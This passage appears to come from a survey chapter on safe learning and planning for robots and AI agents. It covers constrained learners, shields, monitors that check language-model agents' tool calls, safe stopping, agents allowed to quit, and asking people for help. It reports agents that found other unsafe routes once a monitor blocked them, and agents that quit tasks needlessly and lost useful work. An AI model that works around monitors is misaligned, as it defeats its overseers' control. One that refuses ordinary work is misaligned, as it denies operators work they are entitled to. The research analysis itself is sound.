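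The table compares ADRC with the basic multiplier update and with PID, the version by Stooke and colleagues. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms for improving a neural network's plan in small steps. A violation means the accumulated cost exceeded its limit, and return means total reward.

| Learner and simulated task | When measured | Basic update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, car pushing a box | In training | 68% | 62% | 42% |
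| PPO, racing car reaching a goal | In training | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, car pushing a box | In training | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, racing car reaching a goal | In training | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| PPO, swimming robot | Final plan | not reported | 28% (return 30.1) | 14% (return 29.4) |
| TRPO, swimming robot | Final plan | not reported | 38% (return 28.7) | 12% (return 36.3) |

ADRC has the lowest violation rate in every row of the table, and on the swimming robot it hardly reduced the return in one case and raised it in the other. But the safest learner still violated its limit 29% of the time in training, and the safest final plan did so 12% of the time. The final plans for the swimming robot met the limit on average, which is all that a constraint on expected cost requires, and their costs were below those of many violating runs.

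The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. On the racing-car task with PPO, violation rates varied between training runs by more than 20 percentage points either way. Changing one setting from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate on that task from 20% to 70%, though Zhang and colleagues call their method robust because it beat the older updates at every setting they tried. All the tests were in simulation, where a violation harms nobody.

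### Shields

A shield checks each action the learner proposes before the robot carries it out, and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. The designer has to supply a model of the danger, which can be much simpler than a full Markov decision process. The model must specify which states are harmful and every possible result of each action, but it needs no rewards and, in the strictest version, no probabilities.

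A program uses this model to work out the states in which the robot can always keep itself safe. It starts with all the harmless states and removes any state where every action might lead outside the set. Each removal can make other states unsafe, so the program repeats the check until nothing changes. The shield then allows an action only if all its possible results lie in the remaining set. Every state in that set has at least one such action, so the shield can always replace an action it blocks.

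Suppose a robot is driving towards a staircase. At each step it raises, holds or lowers its speed by one, and then moves that many cells. Braking to a stop from speed v takes v(v − 1)/2 clear cells, which is one cell at speed 2 and three cells at speed 3. The robot is at speed 2 with four clear cells ahead, and the learner proposes to speed up. The robot would move three cells and still be on the landing, so a check of only the next state would allow it. But the robot would then be at speed 3 with one clear cell left, and on the next step it would go over the edge even if it braked. The shield therefore holds the speed at 2, which leaves two clear cells, enough to stop.

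If the robot starts inside the safe set and the model includes everything that can happen, the robot never enters a harmful state during or after training, however badly the learner chooses. The guarantee fails if, for example, a wet floor lengthens the braking distance and the model omits this. In most buildings, every action carries some small risk, so no state would pass the strict test. A shield can then use transition probabilities to find the lowest execution risk the robot could still achieve after each action, and block actions for which that risk is too high. Small risks can still add up over many steps, as with any limit applied to each step separately.

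Shields can also distort what the agent learns. If a shield replaces "speed up" with "hold" near stairs, and the learner credits the result to "speed up", it will conclude that speeding up there is harmless. Removing the shield after training would then be dangerous. Even if the learner records the action actually taken, a robot whose shield wrongly blocks a harmless action will never gather evidence that the shield is wrong.

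### Checking an agent's tool calls

An agent that runs on a language model acts mostly through tool calls, such as a request to cancel a reservation, and several recent systems check each call before it takes effect. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks calls against written rules. For example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only if an earlier call for the same reservation has confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown any part of the trip. A language model translates the company's policy documents into rules written as logical formulas, which people then check and correct.

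Before acting, the agent writes a plan as a small program with branches for different results. An automatic prover checks whether the plan could break a rule, call a tool with invalid inputs or get stuck, and the agent revises the plan if it fails this check. During the task, a monitor checks each proposed tool call together with the earlier calls and blocks it if the full sequence would break a rule. The agent then has to find another action itself, using the plan as a guide, whereas a shield would substitute one.

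Checking the plan in advance is useful because some rules require the agent to act later. For example, one rule requires it to read a file back after writing it. A monitor that only blocks calls cannot make the agent do this, but the prover can reject a plan that omits the step.

He et al. tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful of the four. Every task completed with SOTERIA was completed without breaking the rules.

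| Tasks | Completed without SOTERIA | Completed within the rules without SOTERIA | Violations without SOTERIA | Completed with SOTERIA | Violations with SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 11 | 88.0% | 0 |
| Retail orders (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 | 90.4% | 0 |
| Files and documents (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 34 | 18.6% | 0 |

The other three models also had no violations with SOTERIA, mainly because of the monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verifying plans without the monitor still left 12 violations.

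The zeros show that the monitor works as designed, but they are weak evidence of safety, because the researchers counted violations against the same rules that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some of those rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A harmful call that no rule forbids would pass the monitor and not be counted. The abstract's claim that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off" fits the airline and retail tasks better than the file tasks, where SOTERIA cut the share of tasks completed from 30.2% to 18.6%, though the operator may not want tasks completed by breaking the rules. SOTERIA also raised the average cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80, although it made the file tasks cheaper.

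*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of such systems and found less encouraging results. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. In another, on customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. SOTERIA may have avoided this by giving a blocked agent a checked plan to return to, though the studies also differ in their models and rules. The review gives its lowest rating for certainty to seven of the field's nine main claims.

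Translating the rules is another weak point. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. This supports having people check SOTERIA's rules, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. The models in these tests were not learning from trial and error, but a monitor would protect a learning agent in the same way, because the monitor does not depend on how the agent chose the call.

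### Exploring only where there is a way back

Learning algorithms often assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can eventually recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) instead require that an exploring agent, if recalled at a random moment, be able to return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level.

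In their first test, a robot explores a grid where each square has a height from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The robot can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. The small grid below follows the same rules, assuming that diagonal squares don't count as next to each other.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | Home, height 3 | Height 1 |
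| South | Height 2 | Unknown |

If the robot drops into the north-east square, it cannot climb straight back, because home is two levels up. It has to go round through the unknown square, which it can enter only if the height there is 1 or 2, so the probability of getting home is 0.4. If the robot goes south first, it can see the unknown square from there and can return with certainty. If the height is 1 or 2, the drop is safe, and otherwise the robot stays out. A conventional explorer that values every unseen square might drop straight in.

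The agent also has to know which way home to take. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which one of two paths leads back, both are equally likely to be the right one, and the agent cannot tell which it is. A way back always exists, but an agent that sets off has only a 50% chance of choosing it. They also point out that one cannot always label a state or action as safe in itself. A crossing with a 1% chance of stranding the agent may be acceptable once but not a hundred times.

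Deciding whether any plan meets the safety level is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a stricter test that it can calculate quickly. It first finds the best plan for returning home, which gives each state a cautious estimate of the chance of getting back. It then finds the most informative exploration plan that keeps the average of this estimate, with a further correction for uncertainty, above the safety level. After every step, the agent updates its beliefs and repeats both calculations. The algorithm can overestimate the risk considerably. In one grid, it calculated a 0.4 chance of being stranded when the true chance was 0.2.

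A larger test used a simulated rover on 2 square kilometres of Mars, modelled from real height data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Without a safety requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214 on a measure of information gained about the terrain. It scored 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 at 0.70. A return requirement can therefore help an agent learn more, because an agent that is stuck learns little. But a safety level of 0.70 allows up to a 30% chance that the rover cannot get home, which few people would accept for a real rover.

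*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) repeated the experiment on a smaller area with a model that treats neighbouring places as similar. A rover that avoided dangerous slopes but did not check for a way back quickly got stuck. The opposite failure is just as serious in the hospital, where a robot could knock down a patient, drive home and still meet every requirement to return. The hospital would therefore have to treat the injury as a state from which there is no way back.

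### Why no agent can learn safely from nothing

Suppose an agent faces two switches and knows only that one of them does irreversible harm. If it presses the left one first with probability p and the right one first with probability q, its chance of causing harm is at least p if the left switch is the harmful one and at least q if the right one is. If both chances must stay within a limit Δ, p + q can be at most 2Δ. With Δ = 0.01, the agent must leave both switches alone at least 98% of the time, and then it learns nothing about them. No learning algorithm can avoid this limit, because the agent has no experience to learn from before the first press. The agent can safely leave the switches alone only if it already knows that doing nothing is harmless.

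One reply is that people learn dangerous skills by starting small. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice who lifts a model helicopter just off the ground, puts it down and goes a little higher each time. This works because the novice already knows that a low fall does less damage than a high one, and that the controls work similarly at both heights. The Mars rover likewise needs a belief about how the ground it has seen relates to the ground it hasn't. An agent that treats every place as unrelated to the others can learn whether a place is dangerous only by going there.

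Simulation does not avoid the problem either, because someone has to know enough about the world to build the simulator. Each method in the table starts with some knowledge about the world.

| Method | Knowledge it starts from | What it limits during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted risk, learned multiplier | A signal for harm. To train without real harm, a simulator, which is a model | Nothing reliably |
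| Constrained Policy Optimization | A starting plan that meets the limit | Expected cost, approximately |
| Shield | A partial model with every dangerous result | Entry into harmful states |
| Checks on tool calls | Rules from policy documents and the people who check them | Calls that break a written rule |
| Returnable exploration | Beliefs that link unseen places to seen ones | The chance of being unable to return |

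*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* mentions other methods that have formal guarantees but require a safe starting plan. An agent can also get outside knowledge from a person, such as a mentor who takes over in unfamiliar situations.

How fast an agent can learn safely depends on what it already knows. Suppose the hospital robot has a safe plan, asking the porter, with a known risk of 0.1%, and wants to learn about the corridor. If it knows nothing about the corridor, it has to plan as if every corridor trip will cause harm. To keep its average risk within 1%, it can take the corridor on only 0.9% of its trips, so it needs about 33,000 deliveries to make 300 corridor trips. If the hospital has good reason to believe that the corridor's risk is at most 5%, the robot can take it on 18% of trips and finish in about 1,600 deliveries. Both schedules keep only the average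 risk within the limit. If the limit applies to each trip separately, the robot cannot try the corridor until somebody has shown by other means that its risk is below 1%.

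## Declining and stopping

An agent that finds no plan within its risk limit can decline the task. Once it has started, it can only stop and leave the task unfinished. The British standards body BSI (2023) treats the two together, defining "abort criteria" for trials of automated vehicles as conditions that require either "termination or non-initiation". But unlike declining, which changes nothing, stopping leaves the world in whatever state the unfinished plan has produced.

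### Half-finished tasks

Suppose the ramp is the hospital robot's only route and the penalty for a harmful failure is H = 1,000. The trip has an expected value of −21, so the robot should decline. Now suppose it learns the value of H only when it is halfway up. The remaining risk of harm is 2.02%. If all the harmless failures happen on the upper half, the robot's chance of delivering the sample is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.909, so continuing has an expected value of 9.1 − 20.2 = −11.1.

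If the robot halts on the slope instead, it blocks the ramp, which is worth −2, and has perhaps a 1% chance of injuring somebody who tries to squeeze past, so halting is worth −12 in total. Backing down with a 1.5% risk of injury would be worth −15. So the robot should finish the trip, even though it should not have started it. With these figures, the same is true for any H between 300 and about 1,090.

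Stopping a database migration midway can be worse than never starting it. Before an agent moves a company's customer records, they are all in the old database, and afterwards they are all in the new one. If the agent stops midway, an application that reads only one of the databases will miss some of the customers. An agent that stopped there because it was unsure it could finish would cause the kind of failure it was trying to avoid.

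### When to stop

An agent with belief state b should stop when V_stop(b) is greater than V_continue(b). The value of stopping has to include any harm during or after the halt. The value of continuing has to include the chance to stop later:

V_continue(b) = R(b, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | a, b) max{V_stop(b′), V_continue(b′)},

where a is the plan's next action and b′ is the belief after observation o. Effort already spent appears in neither value, though it may have shortened the work that remains.

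Sun, Hu and Ye (2025), in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, work this out for machines such as drones, which can develop a hidden defect in flight. An unfinished mission costs C_m, and a crash costs a further C_s. Let κ(t) be the probability of a crash within time t, w the time needed to get home now, and T the time needed to finish the mission and then get home. Stopping has an expected cost of C_m + C_s κ(w). Carrying on to the end costs (C_m + C_s) κ(T). Stopping is therefore cheaper when

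C_s [κ(T) − κ(w)] > C_m [1 − κ(T)].

The left side is the cost of a crash times the amount by which stopping reduces the risk of one. The right side is the cost of an unfinished mission times the chance of finishing the mission by continuing. The table applies the rule to a hypothetical drone that needs two minutes to get home, with C_m = 1 and C_s = 4.

| Condition of the drone | Risk of a crash if it stops | Risk of a crash if it continues | Cost of stopping | Cost of continuing |
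|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, 20 minutes left | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Worn rotor, 20 minutes left | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Worn rotor, 4 minutes left | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Fault likely to strike at once, 20 minutes left | 0.80 | 0.82 | 4.20 | 4.10 |

The drone should stop only in the second case. Sun and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, there can be a point late in a mission after which stopping is never worthwhile, even if a defect is certain. In such missions, the common rule of aborting as soon as a defect is confirmed is wrong near the end. They also conclude that a drone in very bad condition should sometimes carry on, because it would probably crash on the way home anyway. This holds only if most of the fault's danger comes in the first few minutes, as in the last row. If the failure rate is constant, a worse defect always strengthens the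 case for stopping.

Waiting can also be better than stopping now or committing to the whole mission. Suppose the drone's rotor is worn with probability 0.6 and 20 minutes remain. Stopping has an expected loss of 1.12, and flying on to the end has an expected loss of 1.21. But if one more minute of flight would reveal whether the rotor is worn, the drone can fly that minute and then decide, which lowers the expected loss to about 0.79. This works only if the agent learns something from the extra minute. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, coding agents' confidence partway through a run was mostly a poor predictor of whether the run would fail.

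### The safe default state

A safe default state is one that the agent can enter and remain in without doing harm. For the hospital robot, it might be a parking place at the bottom of the ramp. In other cases, the safe state may involve continued activity. A surgical team cannot simply switch off a heart-lung machine during an operation, for example. Sun and colleagues describe how the machine's operator can keep the blood moving with a hand crank if it malfunctions.

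A designer can require a plan to keep such a state within reach. Let G(s) be the highest probability of getting from state s to a safe default without harm. It is 1 in a safe default and 0 in a harmful state. Elsewhere it satisfies

G(s) = max Σ T(s, a, s′) G(s′),

where the maximum runs over the available actions. The planner finds G by value iteration and, like a shield, blocks any action that could lead to a state where G is below 1 − ε. Moldovan and Abbeel's exploring robots had a similar requirement, but they had to be able to return to their starting state.

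The hospital robot's safest way out from halfway up the ramp is to back down, which carries a 1.5% risk, so G is 0.985. The planner forbids the ramp because this risk exceeds the limit of ε = 0.01. The hospital could build a level landing halfway up where the robot can park out of the way. This would halve the longest distance to a safe state and might bring the risk within the limit.

For the migration, the agent can copy the records while the application continues to use the old database, then check the copy and switch the application over in a single step. It can stop at any time before the switch. When a plan includes steps during which the agent can't stop safely, the agent should decide before starting them whether to go ahead. Careful drivers do this at a junction when they wait to enter until there is room on the far side.

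### The minimal risk condition

Engineers who work on automated vehicles call the safe default a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot be completed. An earlier version from the same year set a higher standard by defining it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised".

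The right place to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. In an example from Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt immediately. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because different faults leave a vehicle with different options.

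It is less clear whether stopping in a lane of moving traffic should count as a minimal risk condition. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a Level 4 system is expected to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a Level 3 system may need a human driver to do it. Stanford CIS (2022), a commentary from the university's Center for Internet and Society, proposes two terms. The attainable condition is the best that the driving system can manage in its present state, and the expected condition is the best that a working system could manage in the same vehicle and surroundings.

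If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be both the best attainable condition and the expected one. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may still be the best attainable condition, but the system is expected to reach the shoulder, so it has failed. Without this distinction between attainable and expected conditions, any system that can stop a car would qualify as Level 4. The argument is convincing, although the commentary says it is hard to tell which parts of a car, such as the brakes, belong to the driving system.

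A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that stopping can cause harm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, treating them as four-way stops. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, and so many requests arrived at once that the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency responders after an earthquake or a fire.

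One stopped car may do little harm, but these cars all stopped for the same reason. Stanford CIS notes in its comments on the blackout that some of the taxis were blocking one another, so they might have to be moved in a particular order to clear the streets. A car that calculates the value of stopping as if no other cars were stopping will overestimate that value. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, which raises the value of continuing.

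UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the accompanying guidance, explains that the rules set out when a vehicle must reach what the drafting documents call a "mitigated risk condition", but not how or where. It lists stopping in the lane as one possibility. In an April comment on the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached this condition in an unsafe place. Under that draft, a car that stopped in a junction might have complied, and the regulator might not have been told.

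### Agents that may quit

Software agents also need a way to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling language-model agents that they could quit made them safer. The tests used ToolEmu, a simulated environment in which a language model generates the replies of the agent's tools. Its 144 tasks involve things like bank accounts, door locks and medical records. Each request is innocent but leaves out something important, and the simulator is designed to create situations where a careless agent is likely to do damage.

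The researchers ran 12 models with three prompts:

- Baseline: the prompt does not mention quitting.
- Simple quit: the agent may quit at any time.
- Specified quit: the agent must quit if it cannot rule out harm from any of its possible actions, or if it lacks information it needs to act safely. It must not quit if it can safely gather that information first.

In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. In the paper's example, the baseline agent sends the money to the first address. The simple-quit agent notices the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. The specified-quit agent stops and asks which address to use.

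The model Qwen3-32B graded every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. A safety score of 3 means almost no chance of harm from the agent's actions, and 0 means severe harm was likely. On average, the simple prompt raised safety by 0.17 and hardly changed helpfulness. The specified prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table shows how seven of the models responded to the specified prompt.

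| Model | Tasks quit | Safety, baseline | Safety, specified quit | Helpfulness, baseline | Helpfulness, specified quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 0.88 | 1.55 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
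| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Some of the gain in safety is automatic, because an agent that does nothing should score 3. If Claude 4 Sonnet had declined a random 72% of the tasks at the start and handled the rest as before, its safety score would have been about 2.45, above its actual 2.22. Its safety gain is therefore not evidence that it could tell which tasks were dangerous. GPT-5 scored 2.11, above the 1.93 expected from declining tasks at random. It may have picked out the dangerous tasks, or the prompt may have made it more careful on the tasks it completed.

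A simulated test like this can show, with little effort and no real losses, that a change of wording alters what agents do. It doesn't measure how often a real agent would cause harm, because the simulator steers every task towards trouble and real tools may respond differently. The scores also depend on the judgement of one model, Qwen3-32B, which simulated the tools, graded the results and was one of the agents tested. Bonagiri and colleagues report no comparison with human graders.

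Small differences in the scores mean little. With the simple prompt, Llama 3.3 70B never quit, yet its safety score rose by 0.10 and its helpfulness score by 0.11. The researchers do not report how often agents quit before doing anything and how often they quit partway, so the results do not show how much half-finished work the agents left.

### Refusing useful work

The objection that an agent with permission to quit will use it to avoid useful work is partly right. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average, but that average includes models that hardly ever quit. Among the five models that quit more than a quarter of the tasks, helpfulness fell by 0.15 on average, while safety rose by 0.73. GPT-4o lost 27% of its helpfulness score, but for most of these models the loss was modest compared with the gain in safety.

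Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and lost almost no helpfulness, but its baseline score was already low, at about 1. In the grading instructions, a 1 means "some small chance" of accomplishing the task. Under the same instructions, an agent that cannot finish should give a clear explanation, so a run can earn some credit without finishing the task.

Every task in ToolEmu contains a trap, so the experiment also leaves out ordinary tasks, where needless quitting would lose the most useful work. Suppose an operator gives an agent 1,000 tasks, of which 10 are dangerous. If the agent quits 7 of the dangerous tasks and 5% of the others, the operator loses about 50 useful tasks to avoid 7 harms. That is worthwhile if each harm is more than about seven times as bad as losing a useful task. If the agent quits 20% of the harmless tasks, each harm has to be about 28 times as bad. Before relying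 on such a prompt, an operator therefore needs to measure how often the agent quits ordinary tasks.

An agent that followed the specified prompt literally would also quit nearly every task, because almost no action is certain to be harmless. A prompt could instead state a confidence target, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmark questions. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents should also be able to ask for clarification or permission, which could save some of the work lost by quitting.

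## Human help as an action in the plan

An agent that doubts its plan can often proceed with a little help, such as a user supplying a missing address or a passer-by pushing a door. A planner can treat asking for help as an action with its own cost and chance of failing. Asking is the usual example of a recourse action, which an agent saves for when its main plan looks too likely to fail.

The term comes from two-stage stochastic programming, which George Dantzig and Martin Beale introduced separately in 1955. The planner makes a first decision x, learns some random quantity b, such as how cold the winter is, and then makes a second decision y, the recourse, to deal with the result. It chooses x to minimise

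c(x) + E[min q(x, y, b)],

where c(x) is the cost of the first decision, q is the cost of the recourse, the minimum runs over the available choices of y, and E is the average over b. Suppose a heating-oil company pays 1 for each barrel it stores in autumn and 3 for each barrel it has to buy in a cold spell, and leftover oil is worthless. It should keep adding barrels to its store until the chance of needing the next one falls to one in three. If emergency oil cost 10, it should continue until the chance fell to one in ten. The cheaper the recourse, the more risk the first decision can take.

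### What asking is worth

With a penalty of H = 100 for a harmful failure, the hospital robot's corridor route is worth 7.5. A delivery with the porter is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.6 before subtracting the cost of the porter's time. Asking for help is therefore better than taking the corridor alone only if that cost is less than 2.1. At the original cost of 3, the robot should go alone.

The porter may also be busy. Suppose the porter comes with probability 0.6, and otherwise the robot loses 1 by waiting and then takes the corridor. If the porter costs c, payable only on coming, asking is worth

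0.6 × (9.6 − c) + 0.4 × (7.5 − 1) = 8.36 − 0.6c,

which is more than 7.5 only if c is below 1.43. In general, if help arrives with probability a and waiting in vain loses w, asking is worthwhile when

c < V_help − V_alone − w(1 − a)/a,

where V_help is the value of the task with help, before paying for it, and V_alone is the value of the best plan without it. If the porter comes less than about 32% of the time, the right-hand side is negative, and the robot should not ask even if the porter's time is free.

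Delays and mistakes lower V_help. If the robot loses 0.5 while waiting for a porter who does come, the limit on c falls from 1.43 to 0.93. If a new porter takes the sample to the right ward only 80% of the time, V_help drops from 9.6 to 7.9. Asking this porter is then worthwhile only if c is below 0.4, even if the porter is certain to come. If the chance of the porter coming is 0.6, asking isn't worthwhile even when c is zero.

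The chance that a helper doesn't come can also push a plan over its risk limit. With Δ = 0.002, only delivery with the porter's help, which has a risk of 0.001, is within the limit. A robot that asks for the porter and takes the corridor when nobody comes has a risk of 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.0026, which is over the limit. To stay within it, the robot has to decline the delivery when nobody comes.

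Sometimes the agent needs only information. Suppose beds block the corridor completely on 15% of trips, and a nurse knows whether it is blocked. Trying the corridor is worth nothing when it is blocked and about 8.8 when it is clear, so its average is still 7.5. If the robot asks the nurse and takes the ramp, worth 6, whenever the corridor is blocked, its average rises to 8.4, so a reliable answer is worth 0.9. If the nurse is wrong one time in five, the answer is worth 0.24. Above an error rate of about 27%, it is worth nothing, because the robot would do best to take the corridor whatever the nurse said.

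### Asking now or later

The robot can also set off down the corridor and call the porter only if it gets stuck, which happens on 19.5% of trips. Suppose the porter costs 3, always comes and can still deliver the sample in time. Each rescue is then worth 6.6, and the plan is worth 7.5 + 0.195 × 6.6, or about 8.8. This is better than either taking the corridor without help or calling the porter at the start. Calling at the start is better than this plan only if the porter costs less than 0.28.

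Asking later works only if the robot can stop safely and call for help in time. A robot that is losing control on the ramp can do neither, so it should ask before it starts the climb. A planner can handle both cases by extending the rule for stopping. At each belief state b, it compares V_stop(b) and V_continue(b) with

V_ask(b) = a [V_help(b) − c] + (1 − a) [V_alone(b) − w].

### Planning around where helpers are

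Stephanie Rosenthal and Manuela Veloso, at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on wheeled office robots called CoBots. The robots have no arms, so they depend on people for jobs such as pressing a lift button. Rosenthal and Veloso modelled people as sources of observations in a POMDP. Each possible helper has a location, a chance of being available, a chance of answering correctly and a penalty for being asked. The robot can then choose a longer route past occupied offices over a shorter one through an empty wing, because people in the offices can help if it gets lost.

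Suppose a robot needs somebody to press a lift button. If it waits by the lift, a person comes along after ten minutes on average. It could instead go to an office two minutes away, where it has a 70% chance of finding somebody who will walk back with it. If the office is empty, the robot returns and waits by the lift. Going to the office takes 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 14 = 7 minutes on average, which is quicker than waiting. But if interrupting an office worker is as bad as five minutes of delay, the total rises to 10.5, and the robot should wait by the lift.

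### Reaching goals that need help

Andrés Franch's *Human-Help in Automated Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) studies robots that may reach a dead end, a state from which they cannot get to the goal alone. His planners add two kinds of human help to the robot's own actions. People can change the world, for example by unlocking a door, or tell the robot something that changes its belief state. With enough help available, a plan that might lead to a dead end becomes one that always reaches the goal.

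His probabilistic planners treat help as scarce and minimise either the probability of using it or the expected number of human actions. These aims can conflict. Suppose one plan needs five human actions on 10% of runs, and another needs one human action on 30% of runs. The first is less likely to need help but has a higher expected number of human actions, 0.5 against 0.3. The first plan is better if most of the trouble lies in fetching a person, and the second is better if most of it lies in the work the person does.

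Andrés Franch shows that a planner can find the best plans efficiently by giving human actions a high cost or by adding a penalty for using help. In his tests on problems with dead ends, the planners solved cases with about 3 × 10¹⁸ states, and their plans included help only when necessary.

Minimising help can be dangerous if the model leaves out harm. Suppose the hospital specifies only that the sample must arrive and that the porter can complete any failed delivery. The robot fails on 10% of trips by the ramp and 20% by the corridor, so the planner chooses the ramp, where harmful failures are six times as common. The hospital would have to add a separate limit on execution risk.

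### Levels of autonomy learned from feedback

An agent often has more choices than working alone or handing over the job. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a robot that chooses a level of autonomy together with each action:

- no autonomy: a person carries out the action;
- verified autonomy: the robot must get approval before it acts;
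- supervised autonomy: the robot acts while a person watches and can take over;
- unsupervised autonomy: the robot acts with nobody involved.

The robot records each approval, refusal and takeover, and uses these records to predict how the person will respond next time. Suppose it needs to cross a road, with a penalty of 1 for asking for approval and 5 for having a person take it across. If the person approves with probability λ and otherwise takes the robot across, asking first has an expected penalty of 1 + 5(1 − λ). This is less than 5 only when λ is above 0.2, so the robot should hand over without asking if past refusals have brought its estimate of λ below that.

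A designer sets which levels of autonomy the robot may use in each situation. The robot cannot try a forbidden level until a person gives permission, a rule that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration. They recommend restricting the robot tightly at first where failure would have serious consequences, such as at a busy junction.

They tested the method on a simulated campus delivery robot. Some crossings had poor visibility, which the robot's model left out, and door colours meant different things in different buildings. At doors and crossings, the robot initially had to get approval or let a person act. The table shows the share of its actions at each level as it repeated one delivery.

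| Level | At the start | After 25 deliveries | After 100 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Person supervises | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot asks for approval | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Person acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

By the end, the robot had stopped asking for approval because it could predict the reply. After 150 deliveries on a single route, it was using the optimal level almost everywhere on that route, but in only about 90% of situations across the whole campus. With random starts and destinations, the campus-wide figure was about 95% after 150 deliveries and close to 100% after 450. The robot needed about 275 pieces of feedback for the single route and 375 for the random ones, mostly in the early deliveries.

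Basich and colleagues prove that such a robot eventually finds the lowest-cost level for every action in every situation. The proof assumes that every situation keeps recurring, that the person's feedback is consistent and settles into a fixed pattern, and that the person will permit the levels the robot has to pass through. The robot learns how the person will respond, but its model of its own actions stays fixed. If a supervisor approved every trip up the hospital ramp, the robot would learn that it no longer needed to ask, although 3% of its trips would still end in harm. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor who understands the robot poorly can also keep it from doing all that it is able to do.

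The person may also notice things that the robot's model leaves out. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), from the same group, describes a robot that gets approval to open doors half the time, apparently at random. Once it adds door size to its model, it finds that the person always approves light doors and never heavy ones. When feedback seems random, the improved robot searches its unused sensor data for a feature that explains it. In simulation, it found the missing features and operated at lower cost. But a tired or careless supervisor's feedback would also seem random, and the robot could then search for an explanation that doesn't exist.

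### Learning to spend a budget of help

An agent may be allowed only a fixed amount of help, such as one call per task. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) first had the agent ask for help whenever the estimated probability of success fell below a threshold. The agent was a small language model working on simulated household tasks in which people gave ambiguous instructions and sometimes moved things. The help came from a stronger model or a search over possible actions, not from a person.

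The threshold worked well for deciding when the agent should give up, but poorly for deciding when it should ask for help with a single step. One call for help would raise the estimated probability of success just above the threshold, the small model would take over and get into difficulty again, and the agent would make another call. It used up its calls and was still in difficulty. The estimate measures how hard the situation is, but not how much a call would change it.

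Min and colleagues therefore put a price r on each call. They estimated the probability of success with and without help from every recorded state, along with the number of further calls that each choice would lead to. The agent asks when

extra probability of success > r × extra calls.

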